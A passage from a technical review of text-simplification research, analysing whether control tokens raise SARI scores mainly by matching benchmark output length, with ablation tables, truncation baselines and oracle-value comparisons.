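Martin and colleagues themselves credit "careful calibration" for the improvement and describe the length token as "adapted to the amount of compression required in a given evaluation dataset". They don't claim that length explains the gain, and in their ablation the length token helped less than the WordRank or similarity tokens.

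Hubarava and Gao found that random or ready-made splits of a dataset can give the training and test sets different distributions of length and reading grade. They advise developers to check for this mismatch before crediting the model for a higher score. A length token can correct the mismatch, but training data that resembled the test set might also correct it.

The T5 experiments give a cleaner view of how the values track the references, because ASSET and TurkCorpus contain the same source sentences. If the search selects different values for the two, the references must be responsible, apart from chance. Sheang and Saggion report these choices for models with a single token:

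| Only token in the model | Value chosen on ASSET | Value chosen on TurkCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| #Words | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| LevSim | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| WordRank | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| DepTreeDepth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

All five searches asked for more change on ASSET, whose annotators cut and rewrote more.

Some of the token values make no sense as descriptions of a sentence. WordRank is a ratio of logarithms, so a value of 0.25 would replace a source word of rank 10,000 with one of rank 10. Taken literally, this means about three quarters of the words in the output would be among the ten most common in English. No simplification looks like that, yet this setting scored 41.40, over seven points more than T5 without tokens. The search adjusted the value until SARI stopped rising, whereas a teacher choosing a value for its stated meaning would never have picked 0.25.

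When a model has several tokens, their best values match the references less closely. T5 with the four ACCESS tokens used identical values on both benchmarks, including a length ratio of 0.95, yet it got the paper's highest score on TurkCorpus and nearly its highest on ASSET, where the references' average length ratio is well below 0.95. In Li and Shardlow's experiments, the search on ASSET's validation set selected length ratios of 0.9, 0.95 and 1.1 for the three versions of the model, and their scores differed by only 0.34 points.

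The strong claim, that tokens raise scores mainly by giving outputs the benchmark's usual length, is therefore still a hypothesis. It fits the results for ACCESS well but those for T5 on ASSET poorly. The chosen token values can't settle the question, because the actual output length may differ from the requested length and the other tokens also affect it.

### Scores for copying and cutting

Deletion strongly affects SARI scores, regardless of the quality of the result. *MUSS* includes a baseline that keeps only the first 80% of the words in each source sentence. It would shorten the London sentence used earlier to "He settled in London, devoting himself chiefly to".

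| Output | ASSET | TurkCorpus | Newsela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 20.73 | 26.29 | 12.24 |
| First 80% of the words | 29.85 | 33.10 | 25.49 |
| ACCESS | 40.13 | 41.38 | not tested |
| MUSS, trained on labelled simplifications | 43.63 | 42.62 | 42.59 |
| Human simplifications | 44.87 | 40.04 | not tested |

Compared with copying each sentence unchanged, cutting off the end of every sentence gains 9.1 points on ASSET, 6.8 on TurkCorpus and 13.3 on Newsela. Neither method adds words, so both score zero for addition, and the whole gain comes from the scores for keeping and deleting words. The reading grade of the Wikipedia sentences also falls, from 10.0 to 7.9.

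Several trained models score no higher than truncation. T5-small without tokens scored 29.85 on ASSET, the same as truncation. A network trained on WikiLarge without tokens or pretraining scored 22.23 on Newsela, three points below truncation. In French, truncation scored 33.44, almost as high as the system that simplified by way of English.

An ablation that starts from such a weak model will show a large gain from any change that makes the model delete more. But truncation still scores 13.8 points below MUSS on ASSET, so blind cutting can't explain the best scores. The truncation baseline shows that SARI rewards shortening, but not how much of the gain from control tokens comes from shortening.

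ACCESS and MUSS also outscored the human simplifications on TurkCorpus, by 1.3 and 2.6 points. The comparison is slightly unfair to the humans, because a system's output is scored against eight references, while each human version is scored against the other seven, with one counted twice to keep the total at eight. This probably lowers the human score, though *MUSS* doesn't estimate by how much.

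Even so, the contrast with ASSET is hard to explain by quality alone. The same ACCESS outputs scored higher than the humans on TurkCorpus, where its developers had tuned it, but 4.7 points lower than them on ASSET, where it had not been tuned. Both benchmarks use the same source sentences, and only the references differ. Some of the drop may come from ASSET's references being better simplifications, but a score that depends this much on the references is poor evidence that ACCESS simplifies better than people do.

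A higher SARI score doesn't necessarily mean closer control. When Hubarava and Gao trained a small Llama model to follow length tokens on Newsela articles, its SARI rose by 1.2 points while its average length error roughly doubled, from 0.35 to 0.72. Elsewhere in their results, higher SARI mostly went with smaller errors.

Tuning to a metric can also work without control tokens. *Metric-Based In-context Learning* tested GPT-3 by putting between one and twenty sample simplifications in its prompt. It scored each human reference against the others for the same sentence and used the top ones as samples. With more than one sample, choosing by SARI gave the largest model its highest SARI scores. Choosing by a version of BERTScore gave it the highest BLEU scores and the lowest SARI. Two smaller models generally got their highest SARI scores from the most heavily shortened samples. The model's weights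 stayed the same throughout, so the choice of samples steered it toward whichever measure was used to select them.

### Three meanings of calibration

The word "calibration" can cover three different things in this debate, and they don't all deserve the same suspicion.

Control tokens can stop a model from copying its input, as they probably did for T5. In Kariuk and Karamshuk's experiments, tokens reduced exact copies on Newsela from 46% of outputs to 5%. The share of words deleted rose from 5% to 41%, closer to the references' 61%, and SARI nearly doubled.

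On the Wikipedia benchmark, control tokens cut copying from 76% to 30%, but SARI fell from 28.30 to 23.89, below the 27.32 for copying every sentence. Kariuk and Karamshuk attribute this to the noisy WikiLarge data. Whatever the cause, a model that copies less still has to make good edits to raise SARI, so a gain from reduced copying isn't necessarily an artefact.

The sceptic is mainly concerned with matching the average reference. The developer finds a single value that suits the benchmark as a whole and applies it to every sentence. This corpus-level setting uses no information about any individual test answer, but it does use knowledge of how much the annotators typically changed, which a model without tokens cannot be given. On ASSET, the rough estimate of the length ratio in *MUSS* was nearly all the knowledge the developers needed.

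The most serious kind of tuning to the benchmark uses oracle values, which are taken from the reference for the test sentence itself, as Sennrich and colleagues did with politeness and Scarton and Specia did with edit operations. ACCESS, MUSS and T5 did not use oracle values for their benchmark results, so it would be wrong to attribute those results to leaked answers.

Hubarava and Gao took each sentence's target grade or length from its reference. This is a sensible way to measure compliance error, because a human writer has met every request. But it means that their SARI scores, which reach 67.65 on public administration texts, aren't comparable with scores from a corpus-level setting.

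### Adaptation as the purpose of the tokens

Defenders can accept most of these facts and still reject the conclusion. Control tokens exist so that one model can suit different audiences, and fitting TurkCorpus with one setting and ASSET with another is an example of that. *MUSS* defends its search this way. A publisher with a few hundred simplifications in its house style could run the same search in about an hour.

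The results on Newsela support this defence. MUSS scored 40.00 there after training only on WikiLarge, with its tokens tuned on Newsela's validation set. The best earlier system in the comparison was trained on Newsela and scored 39.30. Tuning four token values worked about as well as training on Newsela, although MUSS also had the advantage of a pretrained network.

The defence is weak because tuning to a benchmark is not the same as tuning to an audience. TurkCorpus's average length ratio reflects its instructions to crowdworkers, and nobody has shown that any group of readers prefers that amount of cutting. Newsela records a school grade for each version of a text, but MUSS used one setting for the whole Newsela test set, regardless of grade. Li and Shardlow, who work on improving these tokens, concede that the values with the best scores "may be of little help to the end-users with specific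 requirements".

Newsela is also the benchmark where truncating the source text scores more than twice as high as copying it unchanged. Some of MUSS's success there could come from learning that Newsela's editors cut a lot. A teacher might want that kind of cutting, but could also get it from a much simpler system.

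## How much of the gain is due to length

If control tokens raise scores mainly by giving outputs the right length, a length token alone should produce most of the gain. In the ACCESS ablation it produced only a small part, but that doesn't mean length itself mattered little.

### Adding the ACCESS tokens one at a time

Martin and colleagues trained their network without tokens, then with each of the four tokens alone. They kept the token that helped most, found the best second token to add to it, and continued until they had added all four. They trained each version ten times and scored it on the 2,000 validation sentences of TurkCorpus. The table gives the average scores, with 95% confidence intervals for SARI.

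| Tokens in the model | SARI | Gain | FKGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.06 ± 0.25 | | 7.66 |
| DepTreeDepth | 37.72 ± 0.18 | 0.66 | 7.64 |
| Length | 37.94 ± 0.09 | 0.88 | 7.87 |
| LevSim | 38.29 ± 0.66 | 1.23 | 7.53 |
| WordRank | 39.35 ± 0.25 | 2.29 | 7.61 |
| WordRank and LevSim | 41.10 ± 0.14 | 4.04 | 6.86 |
| WordRank, LevSim and length | 41.29 ± 0.27 | 4.23 | 7.25 |
| All four | 41.03 ± 0.39 | 3.97 | 6.72 |

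The length token appears to add little. Used alone, it raised the score less than half as much as WordRank did. WordRank and LevSim together gained 4.04 points without it, and adding it gained another 0.19, which isn't statistically significant. Martin and colleagues explain that the TurkCorpus references remove very little text, so a token for shortening can't help much there.

However, length may matter more than the small effect of the length token suggests. In the response test described earlier, the other three tokens, each trained alone, worked mainly by shortening the sentence. Some of WordRank's 2.29 points may therefore come from a change in length, and a length token added afterwards could not contribute that gain again. The shortening was clear when Martin and colleagues requested values from 0.25 to 1.00. But the ablation used whichever values scored best, which may have been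 milder, and Martin and colleagues don't report how long those outputs were.

A length token can also change the wording, so the 0.88 points for the length token may include some gain from better vocabulary. One of the paper's sample sentences begins "Some trails are designated as nature trails". With only a length token, set to 1.00, the model changed "designated as" to "called", which is a good lexical simplification. But it also dropped the word "learning", which left the ungrammatical phrase "used by people about the natural world".

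The reading grades are indirect evidence about length. WordRank alone raised SARI by 2.29 points while the grade stayed almost the same, at 7.61 against 7.66, whereas heavy cutting should have lowered it. Adding LevSim lowered the grade to 6.86, but adding the length token as well brought it back up to 7.25 without reducing SARI. The best ACCESS model used a target length ratio of 0.95, so the length token may have limited the cutting caused by the other two tokens. If so, SARI on TurkCorpus is not very sensitive to length near the best setting. Differences in sentence splitting could also explain the change in grade.

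Martin and colleagues chose the token values on the same 2,000 sentences they used to compute these scores, so every score with tokens is the best of several attempts. This favours the tokens, but probably not by much, since Li and Shardlow got almost the same ASSET scores whether they chose token values on validation or test sentences.

### What happens as the requested length changes

Li and Shardlow examined length more directly on ASSET, whose references cut more text than those of TurkCorpus. They trained BART-base, a smaller version of BART, on WikiLarge with length as the only control token. They then varied the requested length ratio and recorded the three parts of SARI separately.

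| Requested length ratio | SARI | Deleting | Keeping | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30.18 | 69.46 | 19.27 | 1.80 |
| 0.65 | 40.56 | 59.36 | 56.84 | 5.54 |
| 1.0 | 26.70 | 15.26 | 62.42 | 2.43 |
| 1.2 | 31.10 | 26.03 | 61.46 | 5.80 |

SARI rises by 13.9 points from 1.0 to 0.65. Each of its three parts counts for a third of the total. The higher score for deleting words contributes 14.7 points, more than the whole rise, while the higher score for adding words contributes 1.0 and the lower score for keeping words subtracts 1.9. At 0.2 the model deletes even more, but it also removes words that the references keep, and SARI falls back to 30.18. A developer's search can find the point beyond which more cutting lowers SARI.

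A ratio of 1.0 is not a neutral setting, so the 13.9 points don't measure the value of choosing a good length. Two differently worded sentences rarely have exactly the same number of characters, so most training pairs with that label are probably copies or close to it, and the model learns to copy when it receives the label. Li, Shardlow and Hassan (2022) remark in *An Investigation into the Effect of Control Tokens on Text Simplification*, an earlier version of the same work, that at a value of 1 "the model processes nothing".

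The scores for keeping words support this. An exact copy adds and deletes nothing, so its SARI of 20.73 on ASSET must come entirely from keeping words, for which it scores 62.2. The length-token model's score for keeping words was almost the same, 62.42, when the requested ratio was 1.0.

The other three tokens show a similar dip at 1.0. The last three columns of this table show how much of the rise in SARI comes from adding, keeping and deleting words. "Similarity" is the version of LevSim that counts only replaced characters.

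| Only token in the model | SARI at 1.0 | SARI at a better value | Adding | Keeping | Deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 26.70 | 40.56 (at 0.65) | +1.0 | −1.9 | +14.7 |
| DepTreeDepth | 30.87 | 40.41 (at 0.6) | +0.6 | −1.4 | +10.3 |
| WordRank | 31.77 | 41.37 (at 0.75) | +1.1 | −2.4 | +10.9 |
| Similarity | 32.01 | 42.30 (at 0.7) | +2.3 | −0.5 | +8.5 |

Setting WordRank to 1.25 is meant to produce rarer words than the source contains, which is the opposite of simplification. Yet it scored 39.14, 7.4 points more than a value of 1.0 and only 2.2 less than 0.75. This result is especially hard to explain as control, and it probably occurs because any value other than 1.0 makes the model edit the sentence. Li and Shardlow tested three ways of feeding the tokens to the model, and the WordRank results varied between them, so this figure may be specific to one version.

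The similarity token gives better evidence of rewriting. At its better value, it scored 1.7 points more than the length token, although it scored slightly less for deletion. It was ahead because it added more of the words that the references added (9.14 against 5.54) and kept more of the words that they kept (60.15 against 56.84). *MUSS* reports that this version of the token also worked better than the original in early experiments. Li and Shardlow don't give the output lengths, so length may still have had some effect, but more deletion can't explain the lead.

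### Why deleting words raises SARI

Deletion alone can raise the score. For example, suppose the ten-word source sentence is "Officials postponed the vote because several members were unexpectedly absent", and the only reference is "Officials delayed the vote because some members were away". The reference keeps six of the source's words, deletes four and adds three.

For single words, a copy keeps all six words that the reference keeps and the four that it deletes. Its precision for keeping is 0.6, its recall is 1 and its combined score is 0.75. It scores zero for deleting. A system that kept only the first four words, "Officials postponed the vote", would keep three of the reference's six words, which gives a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.5 and a combined score of 0.6. It would delete six words, including three of the four that the reference deletes, so its precision for deleting would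 be 0.5, its recall 0.75 and its combined score 0.6.

The table gives the scores averaged over sequences of one to four words. The third output in the table is a sound rewrite with the same number of words as the source.

| Output | Adding | Keeping | Deleting | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the source | 0 | 36.8 | 0 | 12.3 |
| "Officials postponed the vote" | 0 | 23.3 | 74.0 | 32.4 |
| "Officials put off the vote because several members were missing" | 0 | 51.8 | 77.8 | 43.2 |

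The cut version leaves out the reason for the delay and rewrites nothing, but it scores 20 points higher than the copy. Much of the difference comes from the longer word sequences that SARI scores. The reference changes a word here and there, and each change breaks up the sequences containing that word. None of the source's seven four-word sequences survives in the reference, so SARI counts deleting any of them as correct. The cut version removes six of them by stopping early.

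The rewrite still scores 11 points higher than the cut, so length isn't the only thing that affects the score. But the rewrite gets no credit for "put off" or "missing", because the reference has "delayed" and "away" instead. With ten references, as in ASSET, a good substitute is more likely to match one of them.

SARI counts recall for deletions, so a model also loses points if it deletes less than the references do, even if all its deletions are correct.

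Li and Shardlow give an example from ASSET, a sentence about clouds of dust in space that reflect starlight. The sentence explains that the clouds look blue because blue light scatters more efficiently than red, and adds in brackets that the same process gives us blue skies and red sunsets. Using a model with all four tokens, Li and Shardlow varied the length ratio and kept the other three at 1.0.

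| Requested length ratio | Output | Measured ratio | SARI | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Exact copy | 1.00 | 19.03 | 0.937 |
| 0.8 | Drops the red sunsets | 0.91 | 25.73 | 0.879 |
| 0.6 | Drops the whole bracket | 0.56 | 41.71 | 0.880 |
| 0.4 | Also drops the comparison of blue and red light | 0.42 | 39.85 | 0.846 |
| 0.2 | Says only that the clouds are usually blue in colour | 0.25 | 36.11 | 0.594 |

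Dropping the bracket more than doubles the score. The remaining text is a reasonable simplification for many readers, but it is copied word for word from the start of the source. At 0.4, the output ends with the claim that "the scattering is more efficient" but omits which light this applies to, and the score falls by less than two points. Li and Shardlow warn that scores for single sentences are unreliable, so the example illustrates how the metric works but is weak evidence of its average behaviour.

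Deletion can score better than copying even when human writers don't shorten the text. *BoschAI @ PLABA 2023* (Knappich, Razniewski and Friedrich, 2023) used summaries of medical research that annotators had rewritten in plain language. In the test set, the references average 27.6 words and the sources 26.2. Returning nothing scored 21.7 SARI, while copying every source scored 15.6.

### BART without control tokens

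Since a ratio of 1.0 is a request to copy, a model trained without control tokens is a fairer baseline. Li and Shardlow don't report one for BART-base, but *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation* (Clive, Cao and Rei, 2021) reports one for the larger BART network trained on the same WikiLarge data. That network scored 39.91 on ASSET and 39.55 on TurkCorpus without control tokens. Adding the four ACCESS tokens raised the scores to 43.63 and 42.62, gains of 3.7 and 3.1 points.

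The next table puts these ASSET scores in order.

| Model and setting | SARI on ASSET |
|---|---|
| Copy of the source | 20.73 |
| BART-base, length token at 1.0 | 26.70 |
| BART-large, no tokens | 39.91 |
| BART-base, length token at 0.65 | 40.56 |
| BART-base, similarity token at 0.7 | 42.30 |
| BART-base, four tokens at mid-range values | 43.34 to 43.99 |
| BART-base, four tokens at searched values | 44.31 to 44.65 |

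BART scored 13 points more without tokens than with a length token set to 1.0. The best length-only result is just 0.65 points above the score without tokens, so nearly all of the rise in the length experiment was recovery from a bad setting. However, the length-token results come from BART-base, while the score without tokens comes from a larger BART. With T5, the smaller network without tokens scored 4.3 points less than the larger one. If BART-base without tokens is also weaker, the length token adds more than 0.65 points.

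Sheang and Saggion avoid that problem by training the same T5 network without tokens, with the length token alone, and with all four ACCESS tokens. Comparing their scores with the ACCESS ablation gives a rough idea of how much gain a length token can produce on its own.

| Network and benchmark | No tokens | Length only | Best ACCESS set tested | Share of the gain from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
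| ACCESS, TurkCorpus validation | 37.06 | 37.94 | 41.29 | 21% |
| T5-base, TurkCorpus test | 37.56 | 38.95 | 43.31 | 24% |
| T5-base, ASSET test | 34.15 | 39.58 | 44.91 | 50% |

A length token alone produced between a fifth and a quarter of the gain on TurkCorpus, where the references shorten the source only a little, and half of the gain on ASSET, where they shorten it more. The sceptical view that the gain comes from calibration to the benchmark therefore fits ASSET better than TurkCorpus, although the best-known match between a length setting (0.95) and the references (0.93) comes from TurkCorpus.

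These percentages count some of the same gain more than once. For T5 on ASSET, the four single-token gains add up to 26 points, but using all four tokens together gained only 10.8, so their effects must overlap heavily. T5 without tokens stayed very close to the source, so any of the tokens could help by getting it to edit. The overlap was much smaller in ACCESS, where the single-token gains add up to 5.1 points and all four tokens together gained 4.0.

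Once a model is editing, the exact token values matter less. Li and Shardlow's mid-range setting specifies a dependency tree 60% as deep as the source's and sets the other three tokens to 0.85. These values already call for a good deal of change, and searching for better ones added less than one point. Li and colleagues also noticed that in the original *MUSS* software, setting every token to 0.8 scored higher than the recommended values, which had been found by search. The search mattered somewhat more for *MUSS* on TurkCorpus and Newsela.

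Training data can also stop a model from copying. *MUSS* compares two networks that had neither control tokens nor pretraining. The one trained on mined paraphrases scored 20 points higher on deletion than the one trained on WikiLarge. That difference adds 6.7 points to SARI, more than the paraphrase model's 5.3-point lead on ASSET. *MUSS* doesn't specify which benchmark the deletion figure comes from.

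Clive and colleagues write that the gains from the ACCESS attributes are "mostly due to being able to calibrate the length ratio", citing the *MUSS* project. The later version of *MUSS* doesn't make this claim. Clive and colleagues' own results don't isolate the effect of length either, because their models use all four attributes together.

"Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation" reports a comparison suggesting that cutting can't be the main cause of the gain on TurkCorpus. The paper keeps BART's weights fixed and trains small sets of extra vectors to steer it, first one general set and then additional sets for each value of the four attributes. Adding the attribute vectors raised SARI on TurkCorpus from 39.06 to 42.32, but the reading grade also rose, from 7.28 to 7.74, and shorter sentences would normally lower it. The gain could still come from matching the references,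 because those in TurkCorpus are long and a longer output may fit them better. On ASSET, the same change raised SARI from 40.12 to 43.58 and lowered the grade to 5.97, so shortening may have contributed more there.

### Comparing outputs of the same length

The same problem arose earlier in research on sentence compression. Napoles, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2011) found in *Evaluating Sentence Compression* that the amount of compression strongly predicts how good a shortened sentence seems. Some systems had appeared better than others largely because they cut less. The remedy is to compare systems only at similar compression rates.

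Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, found a similar problem in summarisation. As one system's summaries got longer, their ROUGE scores rose steeply and then slowly declined. A new system could therefore gain points just by learning the best length. They proposed dividing each system's score by that of a random summariser with the same output length. When they applied this correction to published results, some systems that had seemed no better than their rivals turned out to be improvements.

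A similar correction for simplification could use truncated sources. The truncation baseline in *MUSS* covers only one length, but a researcher could truncate the source to many lengths, score each version, and measure how much higher a system's output scores than a truncated source of the same length.

For simplification, the nearest thing to a length-matched comparison comes from Knappich and colleagues, who didn't use control tokens. They noticed that more than half of the words in their training references also appear in the source, so most of the training signal teaches the model to copy. They gave the edited words more weight in the loss:

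$$\text{loss} = \sum_i \lambda_i \, \ell(y_i, \hat{y}_i)$$

Here ℓ is the usual loss for one word or piece of a word. The weight λᵢ is 1 if the source contains the same word or piece in the same place, and larger if the annotator changed it. A weight of 2.5 gave the highest SARI. The table shows averages over five runs with two sizes of Llama 2. The edit distance counts characters changed from the source.

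| Model | SARI | Words per output | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary loss | 38.0 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, edited words weighted | 41.8 | 25.7 | 53.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, ordinary loss | 39.0 | 24.8 | 33.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, edited words weighted | 42.5 | 25.8 | 60.0 |

SARI rose by 3.8 and 3.5 points while the outputs became slightly longer. The four control tokens raised SARI by about as much for BART-large on ASSET. A gain of this size can evidently come from more editing at the same average length, which supports the case for control tokens. But a developer can also get such a gain without tokens, by making the model copy less. The length match is only approximate, because the outputs for individual sentences can differ in length even when the averages are equal.

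None of these studies makes the comparison that would settle the matter for control tokens. It would need the same network with and without tokens, outputs of equal length and equal opportunities for tuning. One way to do it would be as follows:

1. Train the network on the same pairs with and without tokens, several times each.
2. Give both versions the same tuning budget, such as 64 trials on the validation sentences. The version with tokens would search over token values, and the version without them would search over generation settings, such as a reward or penalty for length.
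3. Let the version without tokens simplify each test sentence, and measure the length ratio of its output.
4. Put that ratio in the length token for the same sentence, keep the other tokens at their tuned values, and let the second version simplify it.
5. Discard pairs whose lengths still differ by more than a few per cent, then compare SARI and its three parts, along with human ratings of the two outputs.

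Taking the length from the other model's output keeps the reference out of both versions and avoids forcing the model without tokens to write at an unnatural length. Forcing a length could put that model at a disadvantage, since it worked less well during generation than training with length did in Kikuchi and colleagues' headline-generation experiments at 50 bytes. Kariuk and Karamshuk tuned a model without tokens but didn't match output lengths.

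If the gap in SARI disappeared at equal length, the gain would be a calibration artefact, but if it remained, the other tokens would be improving what the model writes within a given length. The available figures suggest that much of the gap would remain on TurkCorpus and more of it would disappear on ASSET, especially for a model such as T5 that barely edits its input without control tokens.

Systems without numeric tokens need such a test too. *SimpCue* (2026) replaces the tokens with cues, based on expert annotations, about what makes each sentence difficult. A system like this has no length setting to hold constant, so researchers would have to match the finished outputs by length instead.

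## Choosing the setting for each sentence without seeing the answer

A corpus-level setting is the same for every sentence, so it can only make the model cut or reword more or less across the whole dataset. But a short, plain sentence may need no change, while a long one with an aside in brackets might lose a third of its length, so a length ratio of 0.8 is wrong for both.

The right length also depends on the reader. Agrawal and Carpuat give the example of a news sentence about Paracho, a Mexican town that makes nearly a million classical guitars a year and exports many of them to the United States. The version for grade 5 splits the sentence in two and keeps all the facts, which takes 19% more words than the original. The version for grade 3 has 4% fewer words and mentions only "many guitars". Newsela's average length ratio of about 0.6 would be too low for either version.

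If control tokens do more than match an average, values chosen for each sentence should beat the best fixed values. For a fair test, the choice can depend only on what a real user has, which is the source sentence and some idea of the reader.

### Predicting the values from the sentence and the grade

Agrawal and Carpuat ran this test on Newsela. They trained T5 with five tokens (the four from ACCESS and the word ratio), and then trained a second, much smaller model to choose the values. Their system works as follows:

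1. Measure five features of the source sentence: its words, its characters, the depth of its dependency tree, its WordRank, and the average age at which people learn its words.
2. Estimate the source's grade with a readability formula, and take the target grade from the user.
3. Feed these seven numbers to gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The trees output a value for each of the five tokens.
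4. Put the five values in front of the sentence and let T5 rewrite it.

The predictor learns from the training pairs, whose references supply the true values. It trains in under ten minutes, whereas a thorough corpus-level search can take days.

For comparison, Agrawal and Carpuat gave the same T5 model the fixed values that scored best on SARI, the average values for each pair of source and target grades, and oracle values. They also trained a separate T5 with only the source and target grades as tokens. They measured SARI and counted the outputs whose estimated grade was within one grade of the reference's.

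| How the values were set | SARI | Within one grade of the reference | Unchanged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus-level search | 42.19 | 3.1% | 0% |
| Average for the pair of grades | 44.09 | 32.7% | 0% |
| Predicted for each sentence | 45.65 | 36.3% | 3% |
| Grade tokens only | 43.02 | 39.8% | 34% |
| Oracle values | 53.53 | 56.7% | 12% |

The predicted values beat the best fixed ones by 3.5 SARI points. This is some of the best evidence that the tokens can do more than match an average, because the predictor doesn't use the test reference. A little over half of the gain came from using the average values for each grade, and the rest came from other features of the sentence.

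The grades mattered far more than the other features for grade accuracy. Switching from the corpus-level search to grade averages added 29.6 percentage points, and predicting from all the features added another 3.6. However, the corpus-level search is a weak baseline here. It was maximising SARI, so its values didn't match the average of the references' values. A fixed setting equal to the overall average might have been much more accurate, but Agrawal and Carpuat didn't test one. They also report 12% accuracy for the corpus-level setting on the development sentences and don't explain why it fell to 3.1% on the test set.

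SARI and grade accuracy rank the systems differently. Predicted values have the highest SARI score apart from the oracle, while grade tokens have the highest accuracy. The difference comes largely from copying. The model with grade tokens left 34% of sentences unchanged, compared with 12% for the human editors. When the editor also left a sentence unchanged, copying it guarantees the same grade as the reference. On the sentences that the editors did change, the two systems were almost equally accurate, at 34.2% for grade tokens and 34.0% for predicted values. It follows that grade tokens got about 80% of the editors' unchanged sentences right, compared with about half for predicted values.

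The grade-token model is better at recognising sentences that are already easy enough, but it also leaves alone many that an editor would have changed. Agrawal and Carpuat acknowledge that models with the five numerical tokens have difficulty identifying when a text needs simplifying. A teacher might prefer either system, depending on whether unnecessary edits or difficult sentences left unchanged cause more trouble in class.

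The predictor's success is surprising given how poorly it guessed the true values. Its correlation with them was about 0.57 for similarity and syntactic depth, 0.42 for the two length ratios and 0.39 for WordRank. Even after ideal rescaling, predictions with a correlation of r reduce the typical error of the best constant only by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

which means a reduction of 18% for similarity and depth and about 9% for length. Small improvements in the values were apparently enough to raise SARI.

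The source and the target grade do contain some information about the right values. Longer sources tend to have lower word ratios (correlation −0.33), and versions for higher grades stay closer to the source (correlation 0.49). Part of the second correlation comes from sentences that editors left unchanged. When Agrawal (2023) removed these pairs in *Complexity Controlled Natural Language Generation*, the correlation fell to 0.40.

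### What the oracle gap means

The same T5 model scored 53.53 with oracle values, almost eight points more than with predicted values. The oracle gap is this difference between a system's score with values taken from the reference and its score with values it could get in real use. Here, taking five values from the reference added more than twice the 3.7 points that control tokens added to BART-large on ASSET. Hubarava and Gao's SARI scores also rely on oracle values, so they can't be compared with ordinary ones.

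The oracle values narrow down the possible rewrites considerably, although they don't reveal any words. They also indicate when to copy, since a sentence that the editor left unchanged has a value of 1.0 for every token. With oracle values, T5 copied 12% of the sentences, the same share as the editors.

A better predictor could close part of the gap, for instance by learning which sentences are already easy enough for grade 5. The rest comes from choices another editor would have made differently. Newsela gives one reference for each source and grade, so SARI gives credit only for matching that editor's choices. No predictor could determine whether the editor kept an optional detail. The gap is therefore an upper limit on what better prediction could add with these tokens, and the achievable gain is probably much smaller.

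Even with oracle values, 43% of outputs were more than one grade away from the reference. The grade measure is partly to blame. It uses the Automated Readability Index:

$$\text{ARI} = 4.71\,\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} + 0.5\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 21.43$$

Adding two words to a sentence raises its grade by one. Replacing one word with a synonym three letters longer does the same in a 14-word sentence. The formula was designed for longer passages, where such differences average out. On a single sentence, a good simplification can easily miss the reference's grade. The measure also compares the output with the reference rather than with the grade the user requested, so it doesn't directly show whether a fifth-grader could read the result.

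### Why prediction didn't help on ASSET

Li and Shardlow tried a similar method on ASSET and got the opposite result. They assumed that every sentence has one ideal simplification and that a model given the control values of that simplification will produce it. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained network that reads text, to predict each of the four control values from the source sentence. They tested one version that predicted the number directly and another that assigned a probability to each possible value and took the weighted average.

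Direct prediction scored 42.30 SARI and the weighted average 42.76, both below the 44.58 for fixed values found by search. Li and Shardlow then combined predicted values with fixed ones, which shows which predictions lowered the score. The predicted values in this table all come from the weighted-average version.

| Values | SARI |
|---|---|
| All four predicted | 42.76 |
| Depth fixed, others predicted | 43.97 |
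| WordRank fixed, others predicted | 43.62 |
| Similarity fixed, others predicted | 42.98 |
| Length fixed, others predicted | 41.30 |
| Length predicted, others fixed | 44.61 |
| All four fixed | 44.58 |
| Average of each sentence's references | 44.55 |

Predicting syntactic depth did the most harm. Human writers tend either to split a sentence or to leave its structure alone. The references' depth ratios cluster around 1, with a gap before the lower values, so an average of about 0.8 may match neither choice. The search avoided this by setting depth to 0.35 for every sentence, which pushes the model towards splitting.

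Length was the exception, because predicting it helped. Fixing it at 0.9 while predicting the other values lowered the ASSET score by 1.5 points. But when the other three tokens had their tuned values, predicting length scored only 0.03 points higher than using a well-chosen constant, which is too little to show a clear benefit.

Poor prediction can't be the whole reason for the failure, at least for length. Li and Shardlow's length predictor explained 56% of the variation between sentences, while a correlation of 0.42, as on Newsela, can explain at most 18%. The WordRank predictor was much worse, with larger errors than predicting the average for every sentence would have produced.

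A more important reason is that choosing values for each sentence gains little on ASSET. When Li and Shardlow used oracle values, averaged over each sentence's ten references, the score was 44.55, no better than with fixed values. This is probably because an average over ten people doesn't show what any one of them wrote. The annotators also disagreed about how much to cut, which undermines the assumption that each sentence has a single ideal simplification. The variance that Li and Shardlow report for the length ratio corresponds to a typical spread of about 0.18 among the references for one sentence.

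The Newsela predictor also had two advantages. It was given the target grade, which accounts for some of the differences between versions, while ASSET's annotators weren't writing for any particular reader. It was also trained on the work of the same editors it was tested on. Li and Shardlow trained their predictors on WikiLarge, whose simplifications cut text differently from ASSET's and which contains many badly matched sentence pairs. They acknowledge that predictors trained only on WikiLarge can't provide values for different groups of users.

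Fixed values may also score higher on SARI because a search can pick a value more extreme than those of the human references. With WordRank as the only token, giving each sentence its references' average value scored 35.78. Giving every sentence a value of 0.75 scored about 41.4, although the references' values centre on roughly 0.9 and 0.75 therefore requests far simpler words than the annotators used.

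Two of Li and Shardlow's examples suggest that SARI misses some of the harm each method does. One source sentence describes a television channel, a radio station and a website that outlived the printed magazine they came from. With fixed values, the model wrote that they "have not been taken over by the magazine", which is false. With predicted values, it wrote that they "have also survived", which is vague but true. The SARI scores were 43.49 and 43.48. Li and Shardlow blame the fixed length and similarity values, which forced the model to write a longer and more heavily altered sentence than this source needed.

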